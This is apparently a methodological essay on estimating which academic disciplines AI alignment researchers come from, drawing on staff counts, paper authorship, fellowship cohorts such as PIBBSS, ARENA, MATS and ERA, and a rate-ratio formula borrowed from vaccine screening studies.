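The interviews are more useful for showing why people have their training. Stephen Casper was interested in biology and bioinformatics until he read a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. He then switched to statistics and machine learning while still a student. Ondrej Bajgar took a degree in mathematics. An article he read at university convinced him that AI was important, and he taught himself machine learning and found a job in it at IBM. Both learned machine learning partly because they were already interested in AI's effects on the world, which a CV alone would not show.

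Early in Anthropic's history, an employee looked up the backgrounds of the company's 24 technical staff and found that half had doctorates, nine of them in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None was in machine learning, though the company soon hired two people with doctorates in that field. Of the twelve staff without doctorates, the largest group had studied computer science. The rest had studied physics, mathematics, engineering or biology, except for one who had a high-school equivalency certificate.

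At least 38% of this group were therefore physicists by highest degree. If eight influential ideas came out of Anthropic in those years, physicists would have produced about three of them on average, even with no special advantage. The share of physicists could be quite different if people were classified by their previous job, because many of Anthropic's first employees had come from OpenAI, where they already worked on machine learning.

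The employee thought Anthropic was unusual and did not expect its figures to generalise to the rest of the field. The count also covers all technical staff, including those who built the models. So does a more recent figure from *Shape how AI meets the world*, an Anthropic page for job applicants, which puts the share with no earlier machine-learning experience at about half. Many of these people are presumably software engineers, who mostly count as insiders if the definition covers all of computer science.

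| People counted | Number | Shares | Why it is not a base rate for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early technical staff at Anthropic | 24 | Doctorate in physics 38%, philosophy 8%, biology 4%; no doctorate 50% | One employer, all technical work |
| Recent technical staff at Anthropic | Not given | No earlier machine-learning experience, about 50% | One employer, all technical work |
| Researchers interviewed at Nonlinear | 11 | Scientific or technical degree 100% | Hand-picked |
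| Respondents of Bo and colleagues | 93 | Technical 34%, sociotechnical 28%, governance 27%, normative 11% | Research areas, not disciplines of origin |
| Respondents of O'Brien and colleagues | 53 | Mostly machine learning and computer science | Present expertise, mainly of successful authors |
| Experts in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | 170 | Computer science 63%, philosophy 12%, psychology and cognitive science 8%, mathematics and physics 6%, other engineering 4%, biology and neuroscience 2%, other or none 6% | Experts on AI in general |

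None of these numbers can be used as the share of physicists, philosophers or neuroscientists in alignment. Averaging them would not help, because they measure different things in different groups.

Someone could extend the Anthropic count to the whole field by finding the CV of everyone on each organisation's staff page and coding their disciplinary background. Non-profits and university groups often publish staff pages, but the large companies mostly don't, so a coder would have to piece together their teams from LinkedIn profiles and the author lists of papers.

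A staff page also lists only current staff. A physicist who spent two years on alignment, made no progress and left for finance no longer appears, while a colleague whose project succeeded probably still does. If outsiders leave more often than insiders, today's pages make outsiders look fewer and more successful than they were. Yearly archived copies of the pages would identify most of the people who left.

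### Author records

Using author databases is quicker. An analyst chooses a set of alignment papers, extracts the authors' names, merges different spellings of the same name, and looks up each author's degrees. This method includes academics missing from McAleese's list, of whom there may be many. One project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 as AI safety, of which only about 600 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available, 150 had such a link.

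The mix of authors depends on which publications an analyst counts. Of those 2,328 papers, 657 were about interpretability and only 27 about agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals. Many theorists publish on the Alignment Forum instead. An analyst who counts only conference papers will therefore undercount mathematicians and philosophers, and one who counts only forum posts will undercount academics in machine learning. Counting names on papers rather than distinct people also gives extra weight to large experimental teams and to anyone who publishes a lot.

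A worse problem is that a list of authors, even one that covers every outlet, omits everyone who worked on alignment but published nothing. These people belong in the denominator.

A hypothetical field of 500 researchers shows the effect. In it, 40 of the 100 outsiders and 320 of the 400 insiders publish something. The outsiders produce 4 influential ideas and the insiders produce 32.

| | Researchers | Published authors | Influential ideas | Ideas per author | Ideas per researcher |
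|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 100 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Insiders | 400 | 320 | 32 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The groups perform equally well per author, but the insiders do twice as well per researcher because far more of them publish. An organisation deciding whom to recruit needs the per-researcher figure, since it can't know in advance who will publish.

The distortion grows as the list becomes more selective. If an analyst included only people who had written influential papers, every discipline would have at least one influential paper per author, and the analyst could learn almost nothing about who tends to succeed by comparing disciplines. Histories of the field have the same defect. *A genealogy of AI safety* is a database of 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, such as the founding of organisations and publication of major papers, involving 129 people and institutions. Its compiler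 warns that the number of events in a period reflects how thorough the collection was, not how much work took place. People appear in such a database because they were involved in something notable, so it can help an analyst list ideas but not count the people who tried to have one.

The database suggests that no single headcount can represent the field's whole history. Foundations and strategy, the area closest to philosophy, made up 67% of recorded events before 2014 and 6% from 2024 onwards. The early figure is based on only nine events, but the decline is believable. If the mix of disciplines changed with the mix of work, a count made in 2026 is the wrong denominator for ideas from 2012.

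### A count that would fill the gap

A better estimate needs a list of names that includes people whether or not their work succeeded. McAleese's list covers about 600 full-time equivalents, but it gives organisations and headcounts rather than names. Current and archived staff pages would supply most of the names, and papers and forum posts would add academics and independent researchers. Public grant records are especially valuable because funders record recipients' names before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. Removing duplicates and people who never worked on alignment for long enough to qualify would leave a sampling frame, the list from which a survey draws its sample.

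A random sample of 200 from a frame of 600 people would be enough to estimate the shares of the larger disciplines. For a 10% share, the ordinary standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or 2.1 points. This overstates the error because the sample includes a third of the frame. Multiplying by the finite population correction, √((600 − 200)/(600 − 1)), or 0.82, reduces the standard error to 1.7 points and gives a 95% margin of about ±3.4 points. If outsiders as a whole made up 40% of the field, the margin for their share would be about ±5.5 points.

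This is a real improvement on 125 volunteers, but it is still imprecise. If physicists are 10% of the field and wrote 10% of the influential ideas, a sample at the low end of the range would still make it look as if they had written one and a half times as many as expected, and a sample at the high end only three quarters as many.

Two people should code every CV independently, because coding mistakes can distort the estimate as much as sampling error can. If a coder recognises 90% of the physicists but wrongly labels 5% of everyone else as physicists, a true share of 10% comes out as 13.5%. Comparing the two sets of codes shows how often such mistakes happen, and a third person can settle the disagreements.

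The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. Two coders who each label 10% of people as physicists at random will agree about 82% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is mediocre. The coders would then need a tighter definition of a physicist before anybody relied on the result.

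Missing CVs are the larger problem. Suppose the coders find usable records for 180 of the 200 people, and 18 of the 180 are physicists. That is 10% of the people found, but the share in the full sample could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the missing people are physicists, to 19%, if all of them are. The coders should therefore email everyone whose background they can't find and ask for the subject of their highest degree and their last main job before alignment. A two-question email should get more replies than a half-hour personality questionnaire, and its recipients belong to a random sample.

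At half an hour per person, coding a sample of 200 people would take each coder about 100 hours. Coding all 600 people on the list would take each coder 300 hours and eliminate sampling error within the list. Coding the full list may be the only sensible choice for philosophy, because if philosophers are 2% of the field, the list has twelve of them and a sample of 200 would contain about four.

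## Estimating the mix from fellowship and course cohorts

Unlike author databases, the records of fellowships and training courses list everyone who took part, including people who later published nothing. Organisers usually also have a CV or an application form for each participant. If they published all participants' disciplines, we would know which fields newcomers to alignment come from. Few do, and the clearest published count covers 20 people.

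### PIBBSS

PIBBSS ran its first research fellowship in the summer of 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Its retrospective gives approximate numbers for the fellows' fields.

| Field | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy, mainly formal philosophy and philosophy of science | 5 | 25% |
| Physics, biophysics, complex systems and network theory | 4 | 20% |
| Neuroscience and computational cognitive science | 4 | 20% |
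| Biology, including evolutionary biology and genomics | 3 | 15% |
| Economics | 2 | 10% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 5% |
| Computational social science | 1 | 5% |

Machine learning and the rest of computer science are absent, so outsiders made up the whole cohort. This follows from the programme's purpose, so the cohort can't be used to estimate how common outsiders are in alignment generally. The figures are also rough, because moving one fellow to another row changes two shares by five percentage points each, and PIBBSS does not explain whether it classified fellows by degree, job or something else. The physics row includes network theorists and biophysicists, so even a complete record of what these four people achieved would be a poor test of Wentworth's claim about physicists.

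PIBBSS judged from its applicant pool that it was good at attracting philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, adequate with biologists and computational social scientists, and poor at reaching legal theorists, political theorists and institutional economists. It gave no applicant numbers by field, so the five philosophers may reflect a large number of philosophy applicants or a selection committee that favored them.

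The later cohorts are harder to use. Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran the 2023 fellowship, accepted 18 people and published a list of their projects but no table of their fields. They reported gaining more traction in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory than in the social sciences. The typical fellow was finishing or had recently finished a doctorate, and had about three more years of research experience than the average 2022 fellow.

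The project list only occasionally reveals a fellow's training, so it can't reliably fill in the missing table. One fellow looked for unexpected abilities in groups of language models and drew on his own earlier research into predatory army ants, so he had evidently studied animal behaviour. Another used geometric methods from neuroscience to study language models, but a physicist or a mathematician might do that as well as a neuroscientist. Coding fellows by project would record the field the idea came from instead of the field the person trained in, and would misclassify Adam Shai as a physicist.

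PIBBSS named 12 fellows for 2024 and mentioned a few of their backgrounds, including biomedical research and journalism. It also noted that the projects that year dealt more with current machine-learning systems. The mix of backgrounds may well have shifted too, so applying the 2022 percentages to all 50 people who attended over the three summers would be risky.

### ARENA

ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills to people who want to work on AI safety. Its eighth round ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026 and drew 571 applications, easily its most so far. ARENA gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The higher figure fits its other figures, since eight people with offers could not attend and 27 started. Of those 27, 26 finished.

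ARENA publishes more about its participants than most programmes, but mainly their degree level and occupation. The table compares the eighth round with two from 2025 that have similar reports, ARENA (fifth round) and ARENA (sixth round).

| | Fifth round, spring 2025 | Sixth round, autumn 2025 | Eighth round, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 350 | About 280 | 571 |
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 26 |
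| Holding or pursuing a doctorate | 11 (39%) | 7 (26%) | 12 (46%) |
| Working as software engineers on entry | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Over a year as a professional software engineer | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Already working in alignment or AI safety | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Fields named as examples | Data science, pure mathematics, neuroscience, forecasting, computer engineering | Medical technology, management consulting, cybersecurity, data science | Epidemiology, neuroscience, particle physics |

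The examples in the last row are of little use for estimating shares. Suppose the eighth round's epidemiologists, neuroscientists and particle physicists were all among the twelve people at doctoral level. ARENA names these fields "among others", so the twelve must include at least one epidemiologist, one neuroscientist and one person from an unnamed field. That leaves between one and nine particle physicists, or 4% to 35% of the cohort.

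Occupation is also a poor guide to discipline. Only one person was working as a software engineer when ARENA's eighth round began, though four had worked as one for more than a year. Classifying participants by current job would miss the other three. The eight people already working in AI safety could have come from any discipline, as could the eight doctoral students, whose subjects ARENA does not list.

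The categories also change between rounds. In the fifth round, ARENA counted "AI alignment researchers" and people with published safety work separately, though one person could be in both groups. In the eighth, it counted "AI safety work or fellowships", which includes independent researchers and anyone who had just left another programme. The fall from eight to one and the rise back to eight may be partly due to these changes.

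ARENA describes its latest cohort as its most academically senior, and attributes this to doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers leaving academia for AI safety. That may be right, but groups this small vary a lot by chance. The doctoral share rose by 20 percentage points between the sixth and eighth rounds, with a standard error of about 13 points. It would take several more rounds to know whether more academics are arriving, and data on their thesis subjects to know which disciplines they come from.

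### MATS

MATS is much larger. It received 2,210 completed applications from 2,203 people for its summer 2026 cohort and made 126 offers, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). The programme's announcement, *Summer 2026*, gives a cohort of 120 fellows with 100 mentors. Numbers this large could give a precise breakdown by discipline, at least for the larger fields.

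The admissions figures come from a set of 31 analyses generated on 10 May 2026 (MATS, 2026). The analyses list no author or publisher, but MATS probably published them, because they use application records, mentors' evaluations and internal reviews from five cohorts and recommend changes for the autumn round. Few people outside MATS would have that material or any reason to make those recommendations.

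These MATS analyses hardly cover disciplinary background. The eight listed in *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) concern how applicants were scored, and the eight in *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* (2026) compare cohorts by measures such as education level, gender and publications. None compares physicists with philosophers or computer scientists. The applicant features in *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) include a coding-test score and education level, but not field of study.

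The closest measure of discipline here is the research track applicants chose. Of the 2,203 applicants, 1,683 chose empirical research and 687 chose theory, while smaller numbers chose policy and strategy, technical governance and computing infrastructure. These numbers overlap because applicants could choose several tracks. Like the research areas in the survey by Bo and colleagues, the tracks don't show what field anyone trained in.

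Education level is less informative than it could be because the latest figures are incomplete. The percentages below are from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), where 10.0 is the summer 2026 cohort. The last column is the sum of the four education levels.

| Cohort | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
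| 7.0 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| 10.0 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

The reported doctoral share falls from 28% to 8% in MATS 10.0, probably because the application form changed and the new answers from doctoral students or graduates no longer matched the old category. Taken literally, the figures mean that the number of applicants at doctoral level fell from about 363 to about 177 while the whole pool grew by 70%. But the percentages for 10.0 cover only three quarters of applicants, and the missing quarter is close to the size of the fall. MATS leaves people whose education level is blank out of the table. If everyone missing were at doctoral level, the true share would be about 33%, higher than in any earlier cohort.

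In the table, the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%, and the doctoral share rose in every cohort until the last. Yet the accompanying text concludes that the share of applicants with bachelor's degrees has grown and that the pool is becoming less formally qualified, which is the opposite of what the figures for the first four cohorts show. A table of disciplines could have the same problem if, say, a new form replaced "physics" with "physical sciences".

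Older MATS reports also give degree levels. In winter 2023–24, 10% of the 63 scholars had a doctorate, and 28% either had one or were working on one. Neither the report on that cohort nor the alumni survey MATS ran later in 2024 gives the subjects of the degrees.

### A table MATS could copy

MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026) contains a good model for the missing table. For each gender, it lists the number of applicants, the number who met the mentors' standard, and the resulting pass rate with a 95% confidence interval. For cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, it uses a proxy for meeting that standard.

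| Cohort | Men | Women | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 31 of 377: 8.2% (5.9–11.4%) | 14 of 126: 11.1% (6.7–17.8%) | 2 of 14: 14.3% (4.0–39.9%) |
| 8.0 | 42 of 597: 7.0% (5.2–9.4%) | 12 of 228: 5.3% (3.0–9.0%) | 2 of 20: 10.0% (2.8–30.1%) |
| 9.0 | 45 of 484: 9.3% (7.0–12.2%) | 21 of 205: 10.2% (6.8–15.2%) | 2 of 11: 18.2% (5.1–47.7%) |
| 10.0 | 76 of 918: 8.3% (6.7–10.2%) | 30 of 430: 7.0% (4.9–9.8%) | 1 of 25: 4.0% (0.7–19.5%) |

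In the summer 2026 cohort, women were 31% of applicants whose gender MATS recorded and 28% of those who passed. A similar table by discipline would give two base rates for physicists, for example, which are their share of people trying to enter the field through MATS and their share of those whom mentors wanted.

The confidence intervals matter because some groups are tiny. In 2026, one of 25 non-binary applicants passed, and the ordinary formula would put the lower limit for that group below zero. MATS's limits match those of the Wilson method, which stays between 0% and 100% and works better for small groups. A table by discipline would need the Wilson method too. If 40 philosophers applied and three passed, the pass rate would be 7.5%, with an interval from 2.6% to 19.9%. Their true pass rate could then be much lower than the average for all applicants, or more than double it.

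The count of applicants in each row is also worth copying because it shows how many people have no recorded answer. MATS has a recorded gender for 1,373 of the 2,210 applications (62%) in the latest cohort, and for 54% to 59% in the three before it. Calculating women's share from these records means assuming that the remaining applicants have a similar mix. The gap should be smaller for discipline, since MATS already uses applicants' CVs to grade how relevant their experience is, and someone could code the subject of each applicant's highest degree from those CVs.

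### Coding one cohort by hand

When a programme publishes biographies, anyone can code them by discipline. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* describes 30 people on a fellowship in AI safety and governance. Nine worked on technical safety, twelve on AI governance, and nine on technical governance, which applies technical knowledge to questions of regulation and oversight.

The table codes the nine technical safety fellows by the main-discipline rule given earlier, and treats a doctorate in progress as a finished one.

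| Background in the biography | Main discipline | Outsider if only machine learning is inside | Outsider if all computer science is inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student in applied physics, modelling collective behaviour in ants, cells and centipedes | Physics | Yes | Yes |
| Doctoral student in computational neuroscience, with an engineering master's in language processing | Neuroscience | Yes | Yes |
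| Doctoral student across psychology and engineering, with master's degrees in psychology and computer science | Psychology | Yes | Yes |
| Doctorate in theoretical computer science | Computer science | Yes | No |
| Five years as an engineer at Microsoft | Computer science | Yes | No |
| Undergraduate in computer science and mathematics | Computer science | Yes | No |
| Work with AI laboratories, then founder of an AI start-up | Machine learning | No | No |
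| Research on graph neural networks, and early employee of an AI start-up | Machine learning | No | No |
| One year of a degree in computer science and philosophy | No earlier field | No | No |

Six of the nine (67%) are outsiders if only machine learning counts as inside the field, and three (33%) are if all of computer science does. Physics, neuroscience and psychology have one person each (11%), and philosophy has none unless the student is counted.

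A second coder could reasonably disagree with some of these classifications. The psychologist uses ideas from psychology to improve tests of AI systems, so a coder who went strictly by thesis subject might choose machine learning. That would lower the two outsider shares to 56% and 22%. The neuroscientist has much the same mixture of training as Ines, the hypothetical researcher in the comparison of coding schemes, and is hard to classify for the same reasons.

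The biographies also give too little detail for most of the other schemes. At most three of the nine give the subject of a first degree, and hardly any give enough dates to count the years spent in each field. People write these biographies to introduce themselves, so a fellow who has just moved into AI safety may see little reason to mention a degree in geology.

Even with perfect biographies, nine people would be a very small sample. Three outsiders in a random sample of nine researchers from the field would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 65%. This sample wasn't random, because ERA chose the nine from its own applicants.

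Adding the other fellows changes the mix considerably. The nine technical governance fellows include a lawyer who is also an electrical engineer, a specialist in semiconductors and defence, and a former head of data analytics at Meta. Four of the nine come from outside computer science, if that includes a data analyst trained in political science and software engineering. One biography gives no earlier discipline. The twelve governance fellows come mostly from international relations, public policy, law and economics, and none appears to come from machine learning or elsewhere in computer science.

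With all of computer science counted as inside, outsiders therefore make up 3 of 9 technical safety fellows (33%), 7 of 18 when technical governance is included (39%), and 19 of all 30 fellows (63%). Most ERA fellows trained outside computer science, but that figure is weak evidence about technical alignment research. The programme's labels are also imperfect. One technical governance fellow, a machine-learning specialist from YouTube, was building a model that acts to preserve itself, to study the consequences, which most people would call alignment research.

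Coding the nine biographies takes less than an hour, and a coder could do the same for other programmes that publish biographies. Past cohorts of SPAR and AI Safety Camp, which run research projects for newcomers, would be good candidates, as would the grantees of the UK's Alignment Project.

### Flow and stock

Cohorts measure the flow of people into the field over a given period, while a base rate describes the stock, or everyone working in it now. The two groups can have quite different mixes of disciplines, so even a perfect count of every cohort would not give the base rate.

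Suppose a field has 600 researchers, of whom 5%, or 30 people, are neuroscientists. In one year, 120 people join, 20% of them neuroscientists, and nobody leaves. The field now has 54 neuroscientists among 720 people. Neuroscientists made up 20% of the new arrivals but make up only 7.5% of the field, because most of its members joined earlier. A commentator who used the cohort figure as the base rate would overestimate the number of neuroscientists by a factor of almost three, and so greatly underestimate how much each had contributed on average.

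How long people stay matters just as much. In a field of constant size, the number of people from a discipline equals the number who enter each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay (Little's law). Suppose that 200 people enter alignment every year, 40 of them neuroscientists. If neuroscientists stay two years on average and everyone else stays five, the field will contain 80 neuroscientists and 800 others, so neuroscientists will be 20% of the entrants but 9% of the researchers. If they stayed ten years instead, they would be a third of the researchers.

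No programme seems to have published how long people from each discipline stay in the field. The 2024 MATS alumni survey, which covers its first four programmes, gives a figure for all disciplines together. Of the 72 alumni who answered, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. These 72 were 46% of all alumni, which implies a total of about 157. The share of all alumni still in the field could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't answer had left, to 90%, if they had all stayed. People who have changed careers are probably less inclined to fill in a survey about alignment, so the true figure is more likely to be below 78% than above it.

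The estimate also depends on when people are counted. ARENA's eighth round had 571 applicants, 27 starters and 26 finishers. By the end, six of them had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, all secured before the course began. Six more were in the middle of a hiring process, and most of the rest were applying or planned to. Each of these groups could have a different mix of disciplines, and only people who go on to do alignment research for some time belong in the base rate. Similarly, the organisers of the first PIBBSS fellowship estimated that 11 to 15 of the 20 fellows had gained significant exposure to alignment, and expected that "some of them" would continue to engage with the field.

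Cohorts eventually change the field's mix of backgrounds, and large programmes can change it quickly. Around the time of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS compared its roughly 60 scholars with a field of about 500 technical researchers, and worried that backing too many mentors of one kind might unintentionally steer the whole field. The 120 fellows of summer 2026 are about 16% of the 730 technical researchers that McAleese's growth rate implies for that September. If a programme of that size admitted many more physicists for several years, the base rate for physicists would rise, and a count made in 2022 would soon be out of date.

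### Programmes that select by discipline

The mix in a cohort also depends on whom the organisers wanted to recruit. Nora and Dusan wrote in 2024 that they knew of no other programme that specifically aimed to bring people from fields beyond computer science and machine learning into technical AI safety research. A programme with that aim will have many neuroscientists and philosophers even if they are rare elsewhere.

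ARENA, by contrast, selects for commitment to AI safety and for technical aptitude, especially in Python programming, and applicants must pass a coding test. Many physicists but few philosophers write Python every day. ARENA also advertises in narrow channels, such as the 80,000 Hours job board and its own mailing list, to reach people who already know something about AI safety. A physicist who has never heard of the field is unlikely to see the advertisement, as are most machine-learning engineers.

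In an advertisement for its fellowship for people entering empirical safety research, Anthropic asks for a strong technical background in computer science, mathematics, physics, cybersecurity or a related field. On its alignment blog, Anthropic adds that successful fellows have come from those four fields and other quantitative backgrounds, and that prior machine learning experience is not required. The list shows that physicists are welcome, but it would be accurate even if only one fellow in a hundred were a physicist. A philosopher without technical training would probably not apply.

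This fellowship can directly change the mix of backgrounds among working researchers, because over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. If physicists were common among them, they would soon be common at one of the field's largest employers. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this is happening without numbers for each discipline.

Programmes that aim for disciplinary variety have the most reason to publish a table of disciplines. PIBBSS did so because bringing in different fields was the point of its fellowship. MATS and ARENA, which have no such aim, published education levels and occupations. Pooling the available data on disciplines therefore tends to over-represent outsiders. For example, adding the nine technical fellows from ERA to the 20 from PIBBSS gives 5 neuroscientists among 29 people, or 17%, which is almost certainly too high as an estimate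 for the whole flow.

### Combining cohorts

Suppose that we nevertheless want a combined figure for neuroscientists from the first PIBBSS fellowship and a MATS cohort of 120. The PIBBSS share is 20% of 20 people, which is 4. MATS has published no share, so assume 2%, which is an average of 2.4 people. The simple average of the two percentages is

(20% + 2%)/2 = 11%.

This is wrong, because it gives a cohort of 20 people as much influence on the result as a cohort of 120. The pooled share adds up the people before dividing:

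(20 × 0.20 + 120 × 0.02)/(20 + 120) = 6.4/140 = 4.6%.

The simple average is more than twice as high as the weighted average. If neuroscientists had written 8% of the influential ideas, they would seem to have done worse than the average researcher by the simple average, but much better by the weighted one. In general, each programme's percentage should be weighted by its number of participants, which here means one seventh for PIBBSS and six sevenths for MATS.

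Pooling the two cohorts fixes the arithmetic but not the other problems. The cohorts are four years apart, and a combined figure for entrants should use cohorts from the same period. Both lasted about three months, so counting each participant equally is reasonable, but adding a five-week ARENA course would require deciding whether its participants count as much as MATS fellows.

The same person may also appear in more than one cohort. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA's eighth round were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships or had recently left one. Of the 18 technical safety and technical governance fellows at ERA, three mention earlier programmes in the field, and two of those three had attended ARENA. Anyone pooling cohorts therefore needs names or another way to match records, so that a neuroscientist who attends four programmes is counted only once. The 2,000 to 2,500 fellows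 expected to finish programmes in 2026 must include some repeat attenders. A MATS cohort of 120 is only about 5 or 6% of that total, so PIBBSS and MATS together cannot represent everyone entering the field.

The pooled share depends most on the assumption that 2% of MATS fellows are neuroscientists. It would be 2.9% if none were and 11.4% if 10% were. An error of one percentage point in the MATS figure shifts the pooled share by almost 0.9 points, compared with about 0.14 points for the same error in the PIBBSS figure.

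## Turning counts of influential ideas into rates per researcher

Surveys, staff lists and cohorts can give at least a rough figure for outsiders' share of the field. Comparing that figure with their share of the influential ideas shows how outsiders have performed relative to insiders.

### The formula

The rate ratio is the outsiders' contribution rate (influential ideas per researcher) divided by the insiders'. A ratio of 2 means outsiders have produced twice as many influential ideas per researcher as insiders, and a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

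Suppose a field of *N* researchers has produced *K* influential ideas. Outsiders are a share *p* of the researchers and wrote a share *c* of the ideas. So *pN* outsiders wrote *cK* ideas, and (1 − *p*)*N* insiders wrote the other (1 − *c*)*K*. The rate ratio is

[*cK* / *pN*] ÷ [(1 − *c*)*K* / (1 − *p*)*N*] = [*c* / (1 − *c*)] ÷ [*p* / (1 − *p*)].

The formula divides one set of odds by another. Odds are a share divided by the remainder, so a share of 40% gives odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Both totals cancel out, so it doesn't matter whether the field has 600 researchers or 1,200, as long as the people missing from the lower count have the same mix of backgrounds as the people in it.

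Vaccine researchers have used this formula since 1980 and call it the screening method. They often know how many of the people who caught a disease were vaccinated, and what proportion of the population was, but have no records of individual healthy people. *Real-Time Monitoring of the Effectiveness of Six COVID-19 Vaccines* (Horváth, Ferenci and colleagues, 2022) derives the formula from the infection rates of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, as above. Vaccine effectiveness is 1 minus the rate ratio, so a vaccine that is 70% effective has a rate ratio of 0.3.

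WHO's *COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness estimation using the screening method* (2022) gives an example of how a raw share can mislead. If 75% of a population has received a vaccine that is 70% effective, about half of cases will be in vaccinated people. By the same arithmetic, if outsiders were 75% of alignment researchers and each produced 30% as many influential ideas as an insider, they would still produce about 47% of the influential ideas.

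The formula is an odds ratio. It equals the ratio of risks, however common the outcome, because *p* is the outsiders' share of the whole field, including the people who had influential ideas. *Distributional interaction* explains this in an endnote. Odds ratios that are calculated differently can exaggerate a difference in risk when the outcome is common.

A simpler measure is *c* divided by *p*. If outsiders are 20% of the field and produced 40% of the ideas, the result is 2. This compares outsiders with the average researcher. Because that average includes outsiders, the result is closer to 1 than the rate ratio, which is 2.67. Both measures are legitimate, but readers need to know which one a paper uses.

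The choice between researchers and person-years can matter more. Suppose 100 outsiders stay in the field for two years and 100 insiders stay for five, and outsiders produce 6 influential ideas while insiders produce 15. Per researcher, the outsiders' rate is 0.06 and the insiders' is 0.15, a ratio of 0.4. Per person-year, both rates are 0.03, a ratio of 1. A funder who pays salaries by the year should use person-years, but ideas per recruit may matter more to a programme that pays once to train each recruit. *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* defines the denominator of such a rate as time "at risk" of the outcome. In alignment, that means time spent on research, so a physicist who spends half the week managing an office adds half a person-year for each year worked.

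### Eight ideas out of twenty

Nobody seems to have published a tally of alignment ideas by their authors' disciplines. PIBBSS and Kidd name a few successes, and Wentworth gives no counts in *The Field of AI Alignment*. There is therefore no real data to put into the formula yet, and the numbers here are invented.

Suppose again that outsiders produced 8 of the 20 most influential ideas. Their share of the ideas is 40%, which gives odds of 0.67. If they are 20% of the field, their odds among researchers are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the rate ratio is 0.67/0.25, or 2.67. If they are 40% of the field, the ratio is 1. If they are 60%, it is 0.67/1.5, or 0.44, so they have produced fewer than half as many of these ideas per researcher as insiders.

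Counting all computer scientists as insiders lowers the outsiders' shares of both researchers and ideas. Suppose that outsiders are 20% of the field and contributed 8 of 20 influential ideas, and that computer scientists from outside machine learning are a quarter of these outsiders and contributed 2 of the 8. Counting them as insiders leaves outsiders with 15% of the researchers and 30% of the ideas. The ratio of ideas per outsider to ideas per insider then falls slightly, from 2.67 to 2.43.

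The formula is useful even when *p* is unknown, because the ratio is 1 when the two shares are equal. Anyone who says these 8 ideas prove that outsiders do better is claiming that outsiders make up less than 40% of the field, and would need evidence for that.

### Chance

Even if the 20 ideas are every influential idea the field has produced, luck affected who had them. For example, an outsider might have fallen ill before finishing a paper, or an insider might have got an idea from a chance conversation at lunch. A confidence interval allows for this by treating the list as one of many that the same field could have produced.

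If outsiders produced 8 of 20 ideas, the exact 95% interval for their share runs from about 19% to 64%. They would produce 8 or more of the 20 only about one time in forty if their underlying share were 19%, and 8 or fewer equally rarely if it were 64%. Applying the formula to both limits gives an interval for the ratio.

| Outsiders' share of the field | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
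| 20% | 2.67 | 0.95 to 7.1 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 0.35 to 2.7 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.16 to 1.2 |

All three intervals include 1, so even if the share of researchers were known exactly, this list couldn't firmly establish that either group does better. The first row is borderline. The exact method is cautious, and the Wilson method, which matches MATS's intervals for pass rates, gives 1.1 to 6.3, which excludes 1. Any conclusion from that row would be weak because it would depend on which of two respectable methods was used.

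A longer list would help, but it might need to be very long. If outsiders were 20% of the field and 2.67 times as productive, a list of about 40 ideas would give an 80% chance of ruling out equal performance. If they were 1.5 times as productive, which would still matter a great deal to anyone choosing fellows, the same chance would require more than 250 ideas. Vaccine researchers face the same problem, but have more cases to count. To measure a ratio of 0.4 to within about 0.1 when 40% of the population is vaccinated, WHO calls for 410 cases. Alignment researchers probably couldn't agree on that many influential ideas.

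### Uncertainty about the share of researchers

These intervals treat the outsiders' share of the field as known. Vaccine researchers often make the same assumption about vaccination rates. *Age Distribution of Influenza Like Illness Cases during Post-Pandemic A(H3N2)* took its rates from a telephone survey of the French population and used a simplified method that assumes they are exact. For alignment, the share would probably come from a much smaller sample.

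Suppose a random sample of 125 researchers contains 25 outsiders and 100 insiders. An approximate standard error for the natural logarithm of the ratio comes from four counts, the ideas by each group and the people from each group in the sample:

√(1/8 + 1/12 + 1/25 + 1/100) = 0.51.

Multiplying by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives a factor of 2.7. Dividing and multiplying 2.67 by this factor gives an interval from 0.98 to 7.2. If the share were known exactly, the last two terms would disappear and the same method would give 1.09 to 6.5. Uncertainty from the survey widens the interval only slightly, because about four fifths of the variance comes from having so few ideas. Surveying 500 people instead of 125 would narrow the interval only to 1.06 to 6.7.

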